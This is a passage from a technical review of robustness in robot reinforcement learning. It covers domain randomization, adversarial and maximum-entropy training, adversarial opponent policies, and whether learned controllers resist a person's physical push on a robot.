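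Peng and colleagues then attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck. The bag slid more easily than the bare puck, and its contents changed how the puck pressed on the table. The recurrent policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about the same as before. No simulation had included a bag of chips, so this is some evidence that the policy can adapt to conditions not simulated in training. However, training had varied the puck's friction fifty-fold, and much of the bag's effect was probably to reduce friction.

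The last four rows of the table count against a general ability to adapt. Each of these policies had a recurrent memory and trained without one type of variation but with nearly all the others. Leaving out a random delay of a few milliseconds reduced success from 0.89 to 0.29, whereas a policy that had learned a general method for coping with unfamiliar physics should have lost little. Experience with varied masses, damping and friction evidently did not prepare the policy for varied timing. The two quantities whose omission did the most harm were also the two that changed at every step. A memory can smooth out such noise or learn its typical size, but it cannot predict the next value, so randomization probably taught these policies partly to tolerate variation rather than to identify the physics they faced.

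### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

A designer who randomizes by hand has to guess how far each parameter should vary. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), automated that choice. They expected that once the simulations varied enough, a policy with limited memory could not memorise a separate solution for each one and would have to learn how to adapt.

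Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulation based on measurements of the real robot. Each parameter $i$ has a range with a lower end $\phi_i^L$ and an upper end $\phi_i^H$, which at first coincide. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parameter at random and set it to one end of its range. Draw all the others from within their ranges.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches in the episode.
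3. After 240 results for that end, take the average. If it is at least 20 goals, move the end outwards a little. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards.

Meanwhile the policy trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges, so they keep widening for as long as it copes. The researchers measured the total variety by the average logarithm of the widths,

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

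where $d$ is the number of parameters. An increase of 1 in $H$ means that the ranges have become about 2.7 times as wide on average.

The team tested the method on a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of random orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long to reach a goal or reached 50 goals in a row. The simulated test used hand-picked ranges from the team's earlier work. Each policy also had ten trials on the real hand.

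| Training | Variety $H$ | Mean goals in simulation | Mean goals on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

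The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for 13.8 days, which shared the same architecture and settings. The policy trained with hand-picked ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test matched its training, but reached only 2.7 goals on the real hand, compared with 13.3 for the policy trained with automatic randomization. The team had previously reported 18.8 goals with hand-picked ranges, after tuning them to the hardware used then. When they reran that policy on the altered hardware, it averaged 4.0. Hand-picked ranges can therefore work, but only for a robot close to the one they were tuned for.

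The largest run had both more variety and more training, so its 32.0 goals cannot be attributed to variety alone. Its ten trials also varied widely, with four reaching the maximum of 50 and four others ending at 13 or fewer.

#### Random adversaries instead of trained ones

Varying the simulator's parameters cannot represent an effect that the simulator does not model at all. Akkaya and colleagues therefore added an adversary, as Pinto and colleagues had done. It applied forces and torques to the object and also mixed its own commands into the policy's:

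$$a = (1 - \alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}} .$$

When $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the adversary supplies a fifth of the command. Automatic randomization controlled $\alpha$ and the strength of the forces the same way it controlled the physical parameters.

The team tried training the adversary in a zero-sum game. To their surprise, policies transferred better between simulations when the adversary was instead a neural network with random weights, redrawn for each episode. They suggest that variety matters more than the opponent's strength. Vinitsky and colleagues' later results with populations of adversaries are consistent with this.

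### The Rubik's cube and the toy giraffe

The same hand then had to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The largest run used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up consistently. The scramble took 17 flips and 26 quarter turns, the most quarter turns any cube can require. The best policy completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. It averaged 26.8 successful moves, while a policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply that information too, the average fell to 12.8 moves and the policy never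 completed the sequence.

Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. They report that the policy still completed several turns and flips in each case, though it was "clearly not trained on them". They did not quantify how often the policy failed or how much it slowed down.

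Some of these disturbances resembled ones from training. The random adversaries had applied forces to every piece of the simulated cube, so the policy had already trained against forces similar to a poke from a toy giraffe. Training had also varied the hand's friction and the size of its parts, both of which a glove changes. The strapped fingers and the blanket are better evidence of adaptation to something new, because none of the randomizations listed in the paper tied one finger to another or hid the cube from the cameras.

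### Testing whether the policy adapts

A policy could succeed under varied conditions by using one cautious strategy that works everywhere. To distinguish this from adaptation, Akkaya and colleagues looked at how performance changed within a trial. A policy that learns the physics during the trial should get faster over the first few moves, slow down when the physics changes, and then speed up again.

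The experiment consisted of 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took between 5 and 6 seconds, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. Failures were also most common at the start. The timings include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out early and the average would have improved without any adaptation.

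In separate tests, the researchers made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th:

- **Erasing the memory.** The next flips took longer, although the physics was the same as before. The policy then recovered its speed. It had evidently been using something stored in its memory.
- **Redrawing the physics.** The policy again slowed down and recovered, but it also failed more often just after the change. The researchers think it was still acting in ways that suited the old physics.
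- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually became less common. However, the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

The last result is relevant to any intervention that begins partway through a task. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have locked in information about the healthy hand, or that the policy had less time to learn about the broken one. The way training varies physics may also contribute. Training usually redraws the physics once per episode, but a person who grabs a walking robot changes the physics mid-episode. Muratore and colleagues note that redrawing once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification, and as of 2021 they knew of no work in which an event during the episode triggered the change.

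The researchers also examined what the memory contained by training a small network to predict, from the policy's internal state, whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial the predictions were no better than guesses, but accuracy for the cube's size soon rose above 80 percent. In the Rubik's cube task, accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50 and 60 percent. The researchers explain that size affects the difficulty of turning a face more than mass does. The policy for the plain block turns the block by tossing it, and that policy stored more about mass.

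Even for size, the stored information was coarse. When the researchers divided the range of sizes into eight equal intervals, the uncertainty of the predictions fell from 3 bits to about 2, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely intervals to four. Policies trained on more variety stored more information. Predictions of block size after 4.8 seconds were 68 percent accurate for policies trained on the narrowest ranges and 83 percent accurate for those trained on the widest ranges tested.

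A prediction network can only show that the information is in the memory, not that the policy uses it. The slower flips after erasing the memory show that the policy depends on its memory, but not which part it uses. Together, the two tests make a good case that the policy identifies some of the physics while it works.

### Knowledge of physics and nothing else

Akkaya and colleagues call this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn. In other research the term can include learning new tasks, but each of their policies had only one task. They use the term more narrowly to mean that the policy updates its estimate of $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The policy's parameters stay frozen, and only the contents of its memory change.

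Such an estimate describes how the body will respond to a command, but not who caused a change in the response or why. A stiff joint and a joint that someone is holding may produce the same movements, so a policy that has learned only to predict movement has no basis for treating them differently.

In the one-dimensional example, the policy can counteract a person by mistaking her for a weak motor. Let $b$ be 1.5, with the system at 0 and the target at 10. The policy applies $u = 10$, which would normally move the system to 15, but the person pushes back with $w = -10$ and it reaches only 5. It would also have reached 5 with $b = 0.5$ and no person, so a policy that has learned to expect one of these two values concludes that $b = 0.5$ and applies another 10. If the person keeps pushing as before, the system moves to $5 + 15 - 10 = 10$ and reaches the target despite her. The mistake does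 harm only if she has let go, in which case the system moves to 20 and overshoots by 10.

A policy's memory could also store evidence that a person was present, if training rewarded responding differently to people. Neither the puck simulations nor the robot hand simulations included a person whose pushes meant the policy should do something else.

### When memory made performance worse

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared methods of moving policies from simulation to reality on a different robot arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a puck to a target, and tilt a plate to slide an object to a target. The researchers limited the tuning for each task because they suspected that published successes depended on a lot of it.

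Trained with randomized physics, a memoryless policy and a recurrent one both reached the target in 99 percent of simulated trials. On the real arm, the memoryless policy succeeded in 62 percent of reaching trials and the recurrent one in 14 percent. Both succeeded in 33 percent of pushing trials, and neither succeeded at sliding. The recurrent policy followed the design of Peng and colleagues, but its results differed sharply from their puck results. The recurrent policy may have depended on details of the simulated motion that were different on the real arm.

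Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for a policy to learn the physics, or that more tuning would have helped. Short episodes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues trained with episodes of only about 4 seconds, though these contained more steps.

The simplest method, which left the simulator's physics unchanged and applied random forces at each step, was the most successful. A memoryless policy trained this way succeeded in 86 percent of reaching trials and 81 percent of pushing trials. This fits the argument of Pinto and colleagues that forces can stand in for errors in the model, although no adversary chose these forces. Adding memory reduced the success rates to 10 and 38 percent.

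Valassakis and colleagues also tested Yu's approach of predicting the physical parameters explicitly. The predictions were off by an average of 11 to 13 percent of each parameter's range, and the resulting policy never succeeded on the real arm. They call the problem ill-posed because different combinations of parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, a heavy puck on a smooth table may resist a slow push as much as a light puck on a rough one.

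An implicit method can avoid part of this problem. Eschmann and colleagues point out that their drone policy needs to infer only quantities that affect its behaviour, such as the ratio of thrust to weight. It doesn't need to tell a light drone with weak motors from a heavy one with strong motors if both respond to its commands the same way. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two explanations fit the past but predict different futures. For example, a weak motor and a person's push can have the same effect until the person lets go.

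### Longer memories and wider training

Later results are more favourable to memory. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to control many kinds of walking and wheeled robots, which they generated at random with widely varied bodies, masses and joint limits. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It can draw on up to about 18 seconds of experience, while earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds. LocoFormer's memory also persists when the robot falls and starts again, so the policy can use a failed attempt to do better on the next one.

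In simulation, the researchers tested LocoFormer on ten robots modelled on real machines that had not appeared in training. They scored how far each robot moved towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot individually. A GRU, a common type of recurrent network, averaged 0.37 after the same training. The form of a policy's memory therefore matters a great deal, and varied physics alone is not enough to produce adaptation. This may help explain why researchers using different recurrent policies reached such different conclusions.

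Liu and colleagues then tested the policy under randomization twice as intense as in training. Robots stayed upright longer if the policy first had time to adapt, which is evidence that it can adapt beyond the ranges it was trained on. The test used larger variations of the same types as in training and did not add new types.

A demonstration on a real four-legged robot comes closer to testing a type of change that was absent from training. The researchers locked one of the robot's knees, which they had not done in training, and the policy learned to keep walking on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it switched to walking. A person could immobilise a joint in much the same way by holding it. But training had varied the limits of each joint, and a locked knee resembles a joint with almost no range, so the demonstration doesn't show how far adaptation extends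 beyond the types of variation used in training.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that agents with memory can generalise well to unseen physics after training on varied physics, but limits the claim to settings with a single task. Learning to walk under many kinds of physics gives a policy practice at finding new ways to walk, but not at recognising when to do something else.

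Engineers who build such policies rarely count on them to adapt to arbitrary conditions. Eschmann and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. Eschmann and colleagues designed the training distribution to cover virtually every realistic quadrotor, so that a new drone would usually fall inside it. The network identifies which drone it is flying, but its success on new drones depends largely on the breadth of that distribution.

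*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise says that domain randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the variations in training, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, report that walking robots perform worse when a change in load or friction falls outside the randomized range. To address this, they adapt a learned model of the robot's dynamics to the new conditions and use it to train the policy further. With this method, a two-legged robot could walk with a load of 80 percent of its own weight and on an oiled surface.

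## The case that robustness stays within the trained family

The walking robots that Dai and colleagues studied did worse when a load or a floor fell outside the range used in training. On the narrow view of robustness, this is normal, because training shapes a policy only for the conditions in its perturbation family. Any success beyond them depends on how the task and the neural network happen to work. Some real successes need explaining on this view. For example, Pinto and colleagues trained policies only against forces, and those policies also coped with altered masses.

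### What the training objectives guarantee

Suppose worst-case training succeeds perfectly and finds a policy $\pi$ whose lowest return over the permitted disturbances $\mathcal{W}$ is $v$:

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} J(\pi, w) = v .$$

The policy then earns at least $v$ under every disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$. The equation gives no bound for disturbances outside $\mathcal{W}$, because the minimum is taken only over $\mathcal{W}$.

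In the one-dimensional example, two policies can behave identically in training and very differently outside it. Suppose training allows disturbances of at most 1 per step and starts the system within 2 units of its target. Under the rule $u = -0.5e$, where $e$ is the error, each step halves the error and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the error never exceeds 2. A second policy follows the same rule up to an error of 2 but does nothing beyond it. Both policies earn the same return under every permitted disturbance, so return gives no basis for choosing between them. If a person shoves the system 4 units off target, the first policy cuts the error to 2 and then to 1, while the second leaves it at 4.

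The same argument applies to domain randomization. Its objective weights each simulation by its probability, so a simulation that training never draws has a weight of zero. Even within the trained family, a high average return guarantees little about any single simulation. The fast gait had the better average return but a return of zero on ice.

Control theory can sometimes guarantee robustness to disturbances of any size, but the guarantee may still cover only one kind of disturbance. In the one-dimensional system, the H-infinity bound limits the error energy to four times the energy of the shoves, and it holds for shoves of any size because the system is linear. But it assumes that the motor works as modelled. If a wiring fault reverses the motor, the rule $u = -0.5e$ makes the error grow by half at every step.

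A policy may still succeed outside the family it was trained on, but something other than the training objective has to explain that success. The task may explain it. If the one-dimensional system sat in a bowl, it would roll back to the bottom even under a policy that did nothing. The network may also explain it. A network that has learned $u = -0.5e$ for small errors may apply the same rule to larger ones, as the first policy does, although the return doesn't require it.

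Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, describe a policy that was robust to an error it had not been trained to handle. They took a PPO-trained policy for the one-legged Hopper and added a constant error to one observation at a time. Without errors, its return was 3,548. With an error of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) in the torso's angle, the return was 3,584. With an error of 0.4 radians per second in the torso's angular velocity, it fell to 415. The two errors have different units and may not be equally severe, but a designer who tested only the angle would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

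### Transfer as interpolation

People who use domain randomization often assume that it works only inside the trained family. According to Valassakis and colleagues, the underlying hypothesis is that the real world falls within the distribution of simulations, so the policy can transfer "via interpolation", that is, by working out what to do between familiar cases rather than extrapolating beyond them.

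They worked hard to make the assumption true. For each task, they ran a simple hand-written controller several times on the real arm and again in the randomized simulator. They plotted both sets of movements and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they tested the policies on the real arm and made at most two further adjustments. Each task had between 31 and 67 parameters to set.

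Success on the real robot is weak evidence that a policy trained this way can extrapolate, because the designers adjusted the training family to include the robot. They can include a person's intervention only if they anticipate it. The puck-pushing policies of Peng and colleagues lost most of their success when training left out a few milliseconds of random delay, which suggests that omitting even a small variation can greatly reduce performance.

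In the same experiments, training with random forces worked at least as well as randomizing the physics, even though the forces left every physical parameter unchanged. This result seems to contradict the account above, but Valassakis and colleagues explain it as another kind of coverage, in which the forces spread the simulated robot over more states, with the aim of including those the real robot will visit.

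This suggests measuring the trained family by the states the policy visits in training as well as by its forces and parameters. If the adversary's pushes had already put the robots into similar postures, the improvement Pinto and colleagues found under altered masses could be interpolation.

A policy can still fail in a familiar state, because the right action also depends on what happens next. Suppose a person holds the one-dimensional system 1 unit from its target and cancels every action. The policy has met an error of 1 many times, but its usual correction now has no effect.

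### A family that nobody specified

Training can also protect a policy against disturbances that the simulator never contained. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this without an adversary or random physics, by rewarding a policy for varying its actions:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's actions, which measures how unpredictable they are in a given state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this kind of training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a particular set of altered dynamics.

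The theorem guarantees robustness for a positive reward $r$ only if the policy trains on a more pessimistic reward, $\frac{1}{T}\log r$ plus the entropy of the next state. The designer can ignore the entropy term if the randomness of the physics is the same everywhere, but otherwise the term is hard to compute.

To define the set, let $p$ be the rule that produces the next state in training and $\tilde{p}$ an altered rule. Eysenbach and Levine measure the difference between them along a run as

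$$d(p, \tilde{p}) = \sum_{t} \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde{p}(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds' .$$

This number is large when the altered rule makes a previously common movement unlikely. The set contains every rule for which the average of $d$ over the policy's runs is at most a budget $\epsilon$. The budget allows large changes to the physics in a few states or small changes in many.

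When the policy has a finite set of actions, the budget is at least the number of steps times the average entropy of an action. For example, a policy with an average entropy of 0.5 over 100 steps has a budget of at least 50. More varied behaviour therefore gives a larger protected set. This minimum is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

The set is still bounded. In Eysenbach and Levine's one-dimensional linear example, the altered rule shifts each next state by $\beta$ and adds some noise. The rule belongs to the set if $\frac{1}{2}\beta^2 + C \le \epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. When $C$ is small compared with the budget $\epsilon$, the largest tolerated shift grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so doubling the shift requires about four times the budget.

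Some interventions lie outside the set for any finite budget. If a person clamps a robot's leg, movements that were common in training have a probability of zero, so the ratio in the formula becomes infinite. Eysenbach and Levine also caution that their set differs from the ones used in H-infinity control, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to those.

Their experiments show both the benefit and its limit. In one, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an open table, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The policy from ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some still reached the goal. No barrier had appeared in training, so this is evidence for broad robustness.

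In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the movement was small. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did, so varied behaviour extended the range of tolerated movement by about a centimetre.

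### Seven ways to train a pendulum controller

*Taming the Adversary* directly compares training on forces with training on masses. It tests seven versions of the DDPG learning algorithm on two balancing tasks. In the easier task, a cart must keep a single pole upright. The penalty at each step rises with the pole's angle, the cart's distance from the centre and the motor command, so lower figures are better.

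The seven versions differ in what disturbs the system during training:

- Plain training has no disturbance.
- Mass randomization draws new masses for each episode. The pole ranges from a quarter of its normal mass to eight times that mass, and the cart from half to double.
- RARL uses a learned adversary that pushes the pole sideways with a force of at most 2.5.
- The paper's own method uses an adversary with the same limit but a different objective, the total cost divided by the total squared force. Pushing harder pays off only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared force.
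- Random-force training applies a new sideways force at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.
- The remaining two versions let an adversary interfere with the motor command. One replaces the whole command a tenth of the time, and the other always supplies a tenth of it.

The researchers trained 20 policies with each method and removed every learned adversary before testing. In one set of tests they pushed the pole with a constant force between 0 and 6, and in the other they changed the masses and applied no force. The mass-randomized policies had trained on ranges that included every mass tested. The table gives average costs for the single pole.

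| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Mass randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Regulated adversary | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Command sometimes replaced | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Command always mixed | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Most of these results fit the narrow view. Mass randomization gave the best result for unfamiliar masses and the worst in the force test. Training with random forces gave the worst result for masses, at twice the cost of plain training. RARL made almost no difference in the force test, where the push was more than twice its adversary's limit. On masses, it did slightly worse than plain training.

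The results varied widely between training runs. RARL's cost under the force of 6 had a standard deviation of 19.02 across its 20 policies, so the average is uncertain by about plus or minus 4. The difference between 28.48 and 28.76 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and only the largest gaps in the table deserve much weight.

#### A second link changes the picture

The harder task adds a second link on top of the first. An episode ends with a penalty if the tip falls to a height of 1 metre, and the adversaries push the upper link with a force of at most 5. On this task, the regulated adversary produced the best policies at every force.

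| Constant force | Cost with regulated adversary | Lowest cost among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

Policies trained with the regulated adversary never fell at forces up to 2. They fell in 8 percent of episodes at a force of 4 and in 78 percent at a force of 6. The limit in training was 5, so the sharp increase in falls occurs where the narrow view predicts. But a stronger push is also harder for any controller to withstand, and the comparison includes no policy trained with a higher limit, which could show whether fewer falls were possible at 6. RARL and the four other methods in the paper's main comparison fell more often, in at least 54 percent of episodes at a force of 4 and 87 percent at 6.

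The mass tests support the broad view. The researchers tested nine combinations of link masses, setting each link to half, normal or double its usual mass. Policies trained against the regulated adversary were trained without altered masses, yet they had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, lower even than policies trained on those masses.

Part of this advantage had little to do with robustness, because the regulated adversary's policies had learned to balance better in general. With normal masses and no force, their cost was already about a thirteenth of that of the mass-randomized policies. Averaged over all nine combinations, the regulated adversary's policies had a cost of 0.89, against 1.28 for random-force training, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ninth combination, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, their cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the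 policies whose commands an adversary sometimes replaced.

Random-force training transferred from forces to masses on the double pole, where it came second only to the regulated adversary in eight of the nine combinations. It failed to transfer on the single pole, where it gave the worst mass result of all seven methods. One would expect this difference if success outside the trained family depends on the task.

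Both tasks are small, with one motor and a handful of state variables each, and all the tests took place in simulation. The constant forces were not chosen to do the most harm, so even the good results are weak evidence of performance in the worst case. None of the tests disabled the motor or held the pole in place.

### Why designers can't simply widen the family

If robustness stops at the edge of the trained family, the obvious remedy is to train on a larger one. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, tried this with a robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. The box's centre of mass was unknown, and they randomized 17 physical parameters, including the box's mass and friction and the damping of the arm's joints.

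Ten policies trained on the full randomization ranges from the start succeeded in 0.02 percent of simulated trials and in none of 30 trials on the real arm. Training without randomization did better, with success in 15 percent of simulated trials and in 4 of 30 on the real arm.

The researchers' own method starts with little variation and adds more as the policy improves. It chooses the distribution $\nu$ of physical parameters by solving

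$$\max_{\nu} \; \mathcal{H}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success}) \ge \alpha .$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\nu)$ measures how varied the simulations are, and Tiboni and colleagues set the required success rate $\alpha$ to one half. Each update can change the distribution only slightly. If the success rate drops too low, the method moves back towards an easier distribution before expanding again. The resulting policies succeeded in 67 percent of simulated trials across the full parameter ranges and in 18 of 30 trials on the real arm. The automatic method of Akkaya and colleagues, which widens one parameter at a time, succeeded in 8 of 30 real-arm trials. Tiboni and colleagues think it expanded too slowly to include enough variety.

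The fixed ranges failed largely because the policy faced all the difficulty at once. On six simulated benchmark tasks, gradually widening the range also worked better than fixing it, though fixed ranges failed this completely only on the box-pushing task.

Gradual training doesn't help under conditions where no policy can succeed. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that has to hold its position on a frictionless slope. If its motor can push with at most half the force of gravity on the cart, it can hold still only on slopes of up to 30 degrees. Every policy fails on steeper slopes, so training on them teaches nothing. The researchers suspect such conditions explain why performance on two benchmark tasks, Walker2D and Swimmer, declined late in training. An adversary strong enough to make every policy fail causes the same problem in RARL.

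Even when every condition is feasible, a larger family can require a worse compromise. For example, if the one-dimensional system's family also includes a reversed motor, the memoryless rule that worked well with the normal motor no longer works.

Including implausible disturbances in the family can also make safe actions look dangerous. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that must avoid a circular area, where a fault can reverse the car's steering at any moment. Turning right is risky because the fault could turn the car left into the area. Driving straight past is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. But if the designer also allows for disturbances that turn the car while it is driving straight, driving straight looks dangerous too, and the controller has no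 good choice left.

To remedy this, Seo and Bajcsy restrict the disturbances to changes that recorded data make plausible. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. But the restriction weakens protection against unforeseen interventions. If no one grabs the arm in the recordings, the method will probably exclude the effects of a grab as implausible, and the filter would then not account for them.

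### Opponents that search for weaknesses

People and other robots can respond to what a policy does, unlike constant forces and altered masses. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied how policies cope with opponents that look for their weaknesses. They used simulated humanoid robots that had learned competitive games by self-play, in which each robot trains against earlier versions of its opponent. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

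The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. This training took less than 3 percent of the time steps that the runner had needed. The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, but the runner still fell over without being touched.

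To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the observed positions of the blocker's joints with fixed values typical of the start of a game. Against the normal blocker, the runner's losses rose from 47 to 78 percent of games, but against the new blocker, the runner won 99 percent. The new blocker had been winning because it produced unusual observations for the runner. It also caused patterns of activity inside the runner's network that were very different from those caused by normal opponents.

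The attack's success depended on the game. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses at once, so an adversary gained nothing by lying down. One adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Adversaries trained against two other wrestlers won 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than the normal opponents did. Attacks also worked poorly between four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for a victim to observe. A bystander cannot confuse a policy like Walker2D's without touching the robot, because the policy observes only the robot's own body.

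#### Unfamiliar opponents that do not adapt

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliarity alone could defeat the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that was limp. Each won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and in the running game. The researchers concluded that most victims can handle unfamiliar observations that no one has optimised against them.

This is evidence for broader robustness, but most of it comes from the running game. A random or limp sumo wrestler soon falls over, so it loses no matter what its opponent does. In a penalty shootout, random and limp opponents won between 30 and 50 percent of games.

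The running game also shows that testing with random disturbances can badly overstate robustness. The runner almost never lost to random or limp blockers, but the new blocker beat it in 86 percent of games. A person who steps in front of a robot probably falls somewhere between these cases, because she acts on purpose but hasn't practised against its policy for 20 million time steps, as the new blocker had. Some tactics, though, such as kneeling in the middle of a ring, take no special skill.

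#### Training against the attack

The natural defence is to add the attacker to the training family. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the new blocker, the blocker's success rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A second version of the runner, trained against both blockers, kept most of that skill. It lost to the normal blocker in 57 percent of games, compared with 48 percent for the original runner.

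The researchers then repeated the attack on the improved runners. The newly trained blockers won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues saw some progress in this, because an opponent now had to interfere physically to win. Even so, the defence that worked against the first blocker did not protect the runners from the new ones.

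This process may have no final policy to reach. The new blocker beats the runner that can see it but loses to the runner that can't, while the normal blocker does better against the runner that can't see. As in rock, paper, scissors, results depend on the opponent, so a policy that improves against one opponent can get worse against another.

Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing pool of opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues used populations of adversaries, and Dong and colleagues used herds of them, to apply a similar idea to motor disturbances and forces. This made policies harder to defeat, but they could still be beaten.

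A more recent approach leaves the policy unchanged and estimates how much error it can tolerate. Chen and colleagues, who gave the Hopper policy false readings, let the designer choose an acceptable loss of return and then estimate the largest errors that keep the loss within that limit. They make a separate estimate for each observation, which changes with the robot's state because a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than a stable one. The calculation relies on approximations, so the actual loss can exceed the chosen limit. It also covers only false observations, so a designer would have to test separately how the same policy responds to a hand on the robot's torso.

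## Whether a person's physical interference is resisted like any other force

A hand on a robot's torso affects the policy only by changing the policy's observations. If a gust of wind and a hand change Walker2D's joint angles and velocities in the same way, its policy sends the same commands to the motors, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ depends only on the state $s$, not on what caused it. On this argument, a robot that has learned to counteract forces will also counteract a person, without needing a concept of a person.

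### The same observations, the same response

Suppose a constant push of 0.3 acts on the one-dimensional system. The error stops changing when the policy's correction cancels the push:

$$e = (1-k)\,e + w, \quad \text{so} \quad e = \frac{w}{k} .$$

With $k = 0.5$ the system settles 0.6 units from its target, and with $k = 0.8$ it settles 0.375 units away, whether a person or something else is pushing.

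A person may instead hold the system in one place, in which case the policy determines how hard she has to push. To hold it 2 units from its target, she has to cancel a correction of $2k$ at every step, which is 1 with $k = 0.5$ and 1.6 with $k = 0.8$. The stronger correction reduces the offset under a steady push but increases the force needed to hold the system in place.

Memory can make this worse. A policy can remove the steady offset by adding a fraction of each past error to its correction, which control engineers call integral action. If the rule with $k = 0.5$ also adds a tenth of every past error, the person must apply a force of 1 at first, then 1.2, then 1.4, and 3 after ten steps. If she then lets go, the system overshoots its target by 1 unit.

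The argument assumes that a hand and a gust produce the same observations, and over time they often don't. A hand behaves more like a spring, pulling harder as the robot moves away from it, whereas the force of a gust doesn't depend on how the robot moves. A policy with memory or a camera could learn to distinguish the two if training rewarded it for doing so.

*CompliantBot* shows how training can reward a robot for yielding to a person's hand instead of resisting it. In some simulated episodes, a virtual spring temporarily pulls one part of the robot towards a fixed point. During the pull, the policy earns more reward when the spring's force is smaller. If the designers set the desired force to zero, the weight on the robot's ordinary task drops to zero until the pull ends. The policy receives neither the force nor a signal that a pull has begun, so it has to infer the pull from its last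 ten observations, which cover about a fifth of a second.

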